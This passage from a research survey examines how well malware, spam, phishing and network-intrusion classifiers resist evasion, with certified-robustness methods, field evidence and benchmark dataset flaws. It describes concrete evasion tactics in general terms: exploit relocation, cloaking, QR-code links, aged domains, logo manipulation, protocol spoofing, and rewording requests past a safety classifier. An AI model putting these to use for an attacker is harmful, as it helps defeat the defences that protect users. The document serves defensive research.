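| Detector | False alarms | Delete within one branch | Delete within two | Insert within one branch | Insert anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
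| 100 monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Network trained on single-branch changes | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Network trained on those and on unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The low figure of 7.67% understates the monotone trees' robustness to deletion, because deleting a branch can delete the exploit, and a detector that then labels the file benign is right. Chen and colleagues knowingly include such files in the region and accept this as long as false alarms stay low. They also used an optimiser to find the smallest changes to the monotone trees' inputs that would evade detection, and it succeeded for every file by changing at most 15 features. But none of the PDFs they built from these vectors was still malicious, because the optimiser had removed the exploit.

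The same happened with a gradient attack on the networks. On average, the detectors caught 0.62% of the altered vectors. But when the researchers turned the vectors into PDFs, only about 6% of the files successfully evaded detection, because the changes usually broke the malware.

A better attack on the monotone trees moves the exploit to another place in the document where the document reader will still run it. This combines an insertion with a deletion, as in the Android example. The attack defeated the trees on every file it was tried on, changing ten features or fewer, and the files still worked in a sandbox.

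Chen and colleagues' insertion and deletion guarantees don't strictly cover moving the exploit, although they say they do. One proof covers adding something to the original file and the other covers removing something from it, but neither covers doing both. Moving the exploit nevertheless failed against the network trained on single-branch changes. An attack that scattered insertions and deletions over many branches did evade that network, but it needed up to 3.7 times as many edits as the attack on the monotone trees. The network with all three guarantees still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of a search that combined both tactics, although the search had got stuck and a better one might lower that figure.

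None of these guarantees covers reverse mimicry, because the attack starts from a benign file. The network trained on single-branch changes caught none of 250 reverse-mimicry files. The network with all three guarantees caught 50.8%, and the monotone trees caught 48.8%.

The false-alarm rates correspond to about 2 of the 2,698 benign test files for the ordinary network, 15 for the network trained on single-branch changes and 51 for the network with all three guarantees. At these rates, a mail provider that scans a million benign PDFs a day would get 700 false alarms with the first network, 5,600 with the second and 18,900 with the third. Guarantees may also reduce accuracy more outside this small, old collection of PDFs. Monotone trees detected 99% of malware here, but Chen and colleagues note that Incer's monotone trees detected only 62% over time in a dataset of more than 1.1 million programs.

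### Changes an attacker can afford

An attacker on a social network can change almost anything about an account, but some changes cost more than others. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) used these differences in cost to define guarantees for a detector of Twitter spam accounts.

Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 posts offering accounts for sale on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names $298. Prices also rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that, other things being equal, their classifier never rate an account as more suspicious for having more followers or less suspicious for having a longer name. A spammer who wants to use either feature to look less suspicious has to pay for more followers or a shorter name.

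Attackers can easily change eight of the features, including the number of tweets, the share of tweets with links and the length of the profile text. Chen and colleagues require that when the detector classifies an account as malicious with at least 98% confidence, changing any one of these features to any value does not make the label benign. The detector can still use these features, which provide useful evidence.

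Their detector is a sum of rules such as "if the account is under 30 days old and follows more than 500 people, add 0.7" (an invented example). Only the thresholds matter to such a detector, so the verifier can represent any account by a list of yes/no answers. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It creates two unknown accounts and requires them to agree on every feature the attacker may not change.
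2. It asks an integer programming solver for a pair in which the first account is malicious with high confidence and the second is benign.
3. If no such pair exists, the guarantee holds for every possible account.
4. If the solver finds a pair, training adjusts the rules to exclude it, and the verifier tries again.

The guarantees are global, so they still hold when spammers change their habits. A detector that met all five requirements caught 81.6% of Twitter spam accounts with a 2.4% false alarm rate, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for XGBoost without any requirements. For websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, a detector that met four requirements still caught every malicious site in the test, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. Training took a median of 29 hours for the Twitter accounts and three days for a larger dataset of links, whereas XGBoost takes a minute.

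Side effects weaken the guarantee for single features that are easy to change. The detector records both the total number of tweets and the number per day. A spammer who posts more changes both, so this one action falls outside a guarantee that covers only one changed feature. A separate requirement from Chen and colleagues helps by grouping related features, such as the two tweet counts, and protecting confident detections against any changes within one group.

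The proofs don't cover a spammer who also rewrites the profile text, because this changes features in two groups, even though both changes are cheap. The forum data helped the researchers decide which features to treat as expensive, but the proofs contain no prices, so they don't show that evasion costs at least a certain number of dollars. The division between cheap and expensive features may also become outdated when the market changes.

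### Counting edited bytes

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes without a separate feature map, so a proof doesn't have to track such a map's side effects. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that such a detector's label won't change if an attacker inserts, deletes or overwrites up to r bytes in any combination.

RS-Del is a form of randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability p, and lets the detector vote on what is left. Suppose a share μ of the copies receives the label "malicious", and the attacker then overwrites r bytes. In a share pʳ of the copies, the random deletion removes all r of these bytes, and the remainder is the same as it would have been without the attack. At worst, the attacker wins every other copy, so the new malicious share is at least

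μ − (1 − pʳ)

With p = 0.995, μ = 0.99 and r = 128, pʳ is about 0.526 and the new share is at least 0.516, so the majority still votes "malicious". As in other forms of smoothing, μ is an estimate, here from roughly a thousand copies.

On one collection of Windows programs, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. For 91% of the test files, the predicted label was correct and the guarantee covered at least 128 edited bytes. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file.

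This is nearly the most the method can give at that setting, because the bound falls below one half after 138 edits even if every copy votes "malicious". Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. Huang and colleagues also tried labelling a file malicious on less than half the votes, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on a second collection, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% for a median radius of 68 bytes.

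In support of such small radii, Huang and colleagues report that 83% of the matches from a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with edits of that size. But an attacker facing a neural network can easily append far more bytes to a program. If the attacker appends 1,000 bytes, the random deletion removes all of them from fewer than 1% of the copies, and the proof no longer guarantees anything.

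Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried changed files by well over the certified distance. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate in four of the six cases, which is useful evidence but not part of the guarantee. Gibert, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) likewise consider RS-Del's certificates meaningful only for small edits (*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*).

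A different certificate covers a patch, which is one continuous stretch of altered bytes. Huang and colleagues describe a method by Saha and colleagues that divides a file into pieces of fixed size, classifies each piece and combines the results. Suppose a file has ten pieces and eight are classified as malicious. A patch no longer than one piece can overlap at most two pieces, so at least six will still be classified as malicious. The method requires no random noise, and the patch can contain anything.

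However, two patches in different parts of the file can touch four pieces and overturn the vote. Inserting one byte near the beginning is worse, because it shifts everything after it and may change nearly every piece. Huang and colleagues argue that many published attacks on malware detectors easily break the single-patch assumption.

### Regions built from real sentences

Counting edits works less well for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "He likes cat" is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier guaranteed to keep the same label after any one-word change would have to mislabel one of these sentences. Some researchers therefore allow only synonym replacements, which are closer to what an attacker who wants to keep the meaning would do.

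Many text classifiers first convert a sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and a verifier can only prove properties of these vectors. A proof about a region of vectors may therefore guarantee little about sentences. Researchers in this field call this mismatch the embedding gap, and it is the text version of the gap between feature space and problem space.

Building the verified region from actual rewordings can narrow the gap. In an invented example, an embedding represents each sentence with two numbers. A request for dangerous instructions lies at (0.50, 0.50), and three rewordings lie at (0.42, 0.55), (0.58, 0.47) and (0.50, 0.62). An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.05 around the original contains none of the rewordings. The smallest box containing all four sentences runs from 0.42 to 0.58 in the first coordinate and from 0.47 to 0.62 in the second, so a proof over the box covers all three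 rewordings.

The researcher can test whether the box covers other rewordings by holding some back and counting how many fall inside it. If one lies at (0.55, 0.60) and another at (0.64, 0.52), the box contains half of them. The researcher also needs to count the sentences with the opposite meaning that fall inside. One might lie at (0.45, 0.58), and a classifier proven to give the same label across the whole box would mislabel it. A bigger box catches more rewordings but is harder to verify and more likely to include such sentences.

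A region built from real objects may not contain the next real object. Kezins and colleagues' boxes, for example, had low coverage for the Llama classifier. An attacker can also look for wordings that fall outside the region.

MalSets also relies on a text encoder but avoids this problem because adding a string to an app doesn't change the embeddings of the other strings. The proof therefore holds for any embedding of the new string. Rewording a sentence, by contrast, changes that sentence's embedding, and no simple rule describes how.

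The specification language Vehicle is meant to let people state a property in the problem's own units, such as bytes and seconds, and to translate it into a statement about the neural network's inputs. This suits the packet features that Flood and colleagues chose, because converting a delay in seconds into a number between 0 and 1 takes one line of arithmetic. "The attacker may delay any of their own packets by up to 30 seconds" has an exact translation, as long as the delay doesn't change the order of the packets. "The attacker may insert a packet" is harder to translate, because an inserted packet shifts all later ones. "The attacker may reword the request" has no formula, so the researcher has to use a sample of rewordings instead.

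## Do generated attacks resemble those seen in deployment?

Attackers could use operations such as delaying a packet or adding code to an app, but researchers need records from deployed detectors to find out what attackers actually do. Security companies publish few of these records. Much of the public evidence concerns phishing, in which a fake web page or email tricks people into handing over passwords or other data.

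### Phishing pages that got past a deployed detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning.

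In July 2022, this detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

The tactics on these pages have been known for decades. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) give two examples from this work, restyling a company's name and stretching its logo. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a 2023 talk in which two of the researchers listed 11 evasion tactics.

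Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used gradients to make these pages, but the way they obtained the sample limits what we can conclude from this. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a similar detector in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, used at a company they call Sigma. The detector compares each page with the websites of known brands and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It blocks the page if the score is high, treats it as benign if the score is low, and queues it for manual inspection if the score is in between.

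If the July 2022 sample came from such a queue, it left out every page that the detector had confidently labelled benign, and a successful gradient attack could put a page in that group.

The sample is also small. If 3% of all such pages were made with gradients, a random sample of 100 would still contain none with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Recognising these pages is also hard, because analysts can't tell from an altered logo how its author chose the alteration. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call this a *probatio diabolica*, a demand for a nearly impossible proof, and concede that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients".

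### Why simple tactics are often enough

An attacker has to get past a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks repeated on a large scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped.

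They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack takes, though researchers often use it as one.

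Phishers can also avoid the classifier altogether. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 1,551 malicious emails that had passed the commercial filters of five companies over ten months. Employees had reported these emails, so the study leaves out any that fooled both the filters and the recipients.

Some of the websites behind these emails used cloaking, showing a harmless page to visitors that looked like automated scanners and the phishing page to everyone else. The classifier can then label the page it receives correctly and still miss the attack. Other senders put the link in a QR code so the victim would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. Many attackers had registered their domains weeks in advance because security products distrust new ones. This last tactic does change a feature, the domain's age, but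 the attacker only has to wait, and the change can be much larger than a small perturbation ball would allow.

Ji and colleagues collected 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and used them to test published detectors that compare logos or screenshots. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and identified 13 kinds of visible manipulation, such as changing a logo's colour or font. They also tested changes that people can hardly see, but generated those themselves.

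Some of the failures in this study were not evasions. The researchers ran the detectors on recorded pages, so the phishers may never have faced these models. One detector, Phishpedia, caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands it knew, and 88.0% after Ji and colleagues added more versions of the brands' logos to its reference list. Many of the pages it first missed had apparently just copied a version of a logo that wasn't on the list.

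There is little comparable field evidence on learned network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on these detectors are impractical, still citing work by Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, that outsiders can't readily query the detector and that traffic features constrain one another. It describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as much more practical. The laboratory results on Kitsune give this some support, since random delays alone got most of the botnet packets past it.

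### Should a defender prepare for attacks nobody has seen?

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) also cites the fact that no one has identified a real attacker who computes gradients. But an attack can be missing from the record because it is impossible, because nobody recognised it, or because attackers haven't needed it yet.

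Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the GCG attack, which picks promising changes using gradients, tries many of them and keeps the best. In response to the objection that real attackers don't work this way, the paper argues that they could pick the changes at random and otherwise follow the same steps. This would probably take more attempts but could produce the same kind of evasive file.

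A defence designed only for known attacks may also fail once someone studies it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) makes this point about defences that only stop standard gradient attacks from working. Its new attack techniques circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined, all nine of which had been accepted at a leading conference. The paper concludes that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

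This is a good argument for worst-case tests, which can cover attacks nobody has used yet, but it doesn't justify confining them to a perturbation ball. A phishing page without a logo can lie far outside a small ball around the original screenshot, and cloaking replaces the page entirely. Records of real attacks can help a defender choose a better region for the worst-case search.

Apruzzese and colleagues also recommend that defenders consider cost and address the most likely attacks first. This is sensible for a company whose detector fails when a logo changes colour, but it becomes risky if the company assumes that attackers will keep using the same tactics after it has blocked them.

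| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A misclassified vector | The model has a weakness | Whether any real attack produces the vector |
| A working attack built by researchers | Evasion is possible under the conditions tested | Whether attackers use it |
| An attack recorded in deployment | Somebody has used the tactic | How common it is and what else attackers could do |
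| No recorded case | The attack is probably rare, if the sample is representative and analysts would recognise it | Whether the attack is possible |

### Bad design smells in benchmark traffic

Real network traffic contains private information and is hard to label, so researchers mostly use synthetic recordings. Dataset makers run scripted attacks and simulated everyday activity on a test network and capture the packets. Researchers often judge generated attacks by how closely they resemble these recordings, which helps only if the recordings are realistic.

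Flood examined seven widely used datasets and more than 65 classes of attack for "bad data design smells". The term comes from software engineering, where a "smell" is a sign of questionable design. In a dataset, it is a sign that a choice made in generating, processing or labelling the traffic could bias experiments. A smell doesn't by itself invalidate a result. Flood defines six:

| Smell | Meaning | Example |
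|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | The attacks hardly vary | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 targets the same web page, and 97% of the flows have replies totalling about 11,595 bytes |
| Highly dependent features | A feature unrelated to how the attack works gives it away | In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the packets' time-to-live values separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy |
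| Unclear ground truth | Background traffic carries an attack label | In TON_IoT, ordinary address lookups make up 55% of the working flows labelled denial of service |
| Wrong labels | Labels contradict the traffic | In the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS2017, whole stages of an infiltration attack are labelled benign |
| Traffic collapse | The attack failed, leaving almost identical flows | In the same 2018 collection, some password guesses went to a closed port |
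| Artificial diversity | Network faults make similar flows look different | In Bot-IoT, machines resent over 34% of TCP packets, compared with a usual maximum of about 3% |

The time-to-live value limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. Operating systems set different starting values, so in the UNSW-NB15 dataset this feature inadvertently identifies the machines involved. A detector can score well by learning which machines the dataset's makers used for attacks.

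### How a timestamp inflated a detector's score

One of Flood's case studies is about CADE, a method by Yang and colleagues for recognising kinds of attack missing from the training data. They tested it on the 2018 collection, training CADE on benign traffic and two types of attack, then adding a third type to the test data and measuring how well CADE recognised it as new. They repeated this with each of the three types as the new one.

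The features given to CADE still included the time of recording. Each attack in this dataset took place within a short period, so CADE could recognise a new attack by when it happened, but a real attacker can choose another time.

Flood and a colleague, Gints Engelen, repeated the experiment without the timestamp. They also tried a corrected version of the dataset, in which other researchers had fixed errors in the labels and the feature extraction. The table shows CADE's F1 scores:

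| New attack | Original data, with timestamp | Original data, without timestamp | Corrected data, with timestamp | Corrected data, without timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.8687 | 0.1214 | 0.4968 | 0.0 |
| Web server flood (Hulk) | 0.9997 | 0.7614 | 0.9988 | 0.9987 |
| Infiltration | 0.9999 | 0.0537 | 0.9929 | 0.9964 |

On the original data, removing one feature lowered the score for infiltration by about 95%. The thesis's abstract probably refers to this result when it mentions dataset flaws "degrading classification accuracy by over 90%".

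However, the score for infiltration returned to 0.9964 on the corrected data, still without the timestamp. SSH password guessing was the only attack for which performance was severely degraded in every version except the original, although Flood writes this of performance in general. For the other two attacks, CADE did nearly as well on the corrected data as it had originally. This is probably because the timestamp had allowed it to pick out the right group of flows even though many were mislabelled. So the flaws in a dataset can make a detector look better or worse than it is, and fixing only one of them can be misleading.

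### When evading a detector is too easy

Another case study concerns AJSMA, a gradient-based attack that Sheatsley and colleagues designed to respect the constraints on traffic features. They tested it on UNSW-NB15, the dataset on which Nasir and colleagues trained their detector. Flood compared AJSMA with a simple trick that needs no gradients. The trick changes the protocol of every attack flow to UDP and gives its timing and time-to-live features values typical of benign traffic.

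The trick evaded every model tested. AJSMA also succeeded every time against the network whose gradients it used, but its success rate averaged 79% against other networks and was 16.6% against a decision tree. Flood could not reproduce the original evaluation exactly, so these figures are not a strict comparison of the two attacks, but they do show that a perfect evasion rate on this dataset does not mean an attack is sophisticated.

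Some attacks that satisfy the original paper's constraints cannot be carried out. For example, the constraints allow an attacker to convert TCP traffic to UDP, but a server that accepts only TCP connections would ignore the converted attack.

Few researchers seem to check for such problems. Flood and Engelen reviewed 38 papers, most of them from leading conferences, and found evidence in only three that the researchers had examined the raw packets. None of the 38 mentioned that some of the recorded attacks had failed. The reviewers often had to infer a paper's assumptions from its methods, so their review shows that checks are rarely reported, but not how many results are wrong. Flood investigated only the four case studies in depth and found problems in all of them, but acknowledges that this sample is too small to be rigorous.

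### What a match with a benchmark is worth

If a generator reproduced the floods in CIC-IDS2017 perfectly, nearly all of its flows would have replies of about 11,595 bytes, because that was the size of the test server's default page. A real flood against a site with larger pages would match the dataset less closely than the generated flows would.

This limits what the comparison between PackGen's flows and recorded floods can show, because the recordings may not resemble other floods. It also limits what can be concluded from the share of benchmark flows that a specification covers. Testing a detector on different datasets, as Flood and colleagues did with their verified networks, is more demanding, but those datasets also came from test networks and can have their own flaws.

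Researchers can't easily measure how far a benchmark is from real traffic, because they would need a realistic, correctly labelled recording to compare it with. Flood had no such recording, so looked for problems within each dataset instead. In one check, classifiers trained on a single feature often separated an attack from the rest of the traffic almost perfectly. Such extreme scores were rare when Flood applied the same measures to mostly non-synthetic data from other fields. This suggests that the benchmarks are unusually easy, though it can't show how difficult real network traffic would be to classify.

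The Hulk flood appears in both the 2017 and 2018 collections. In the 2018 data, a classifier could identify it almost perfectly from the initial window size, the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a TCP connection. In the 2017 data, a classifier using only that feature identified no Hulk flows. A generator that copied window sizes from one collection could therefore produce floods that resemble the attacks in that collection but not those in the other.
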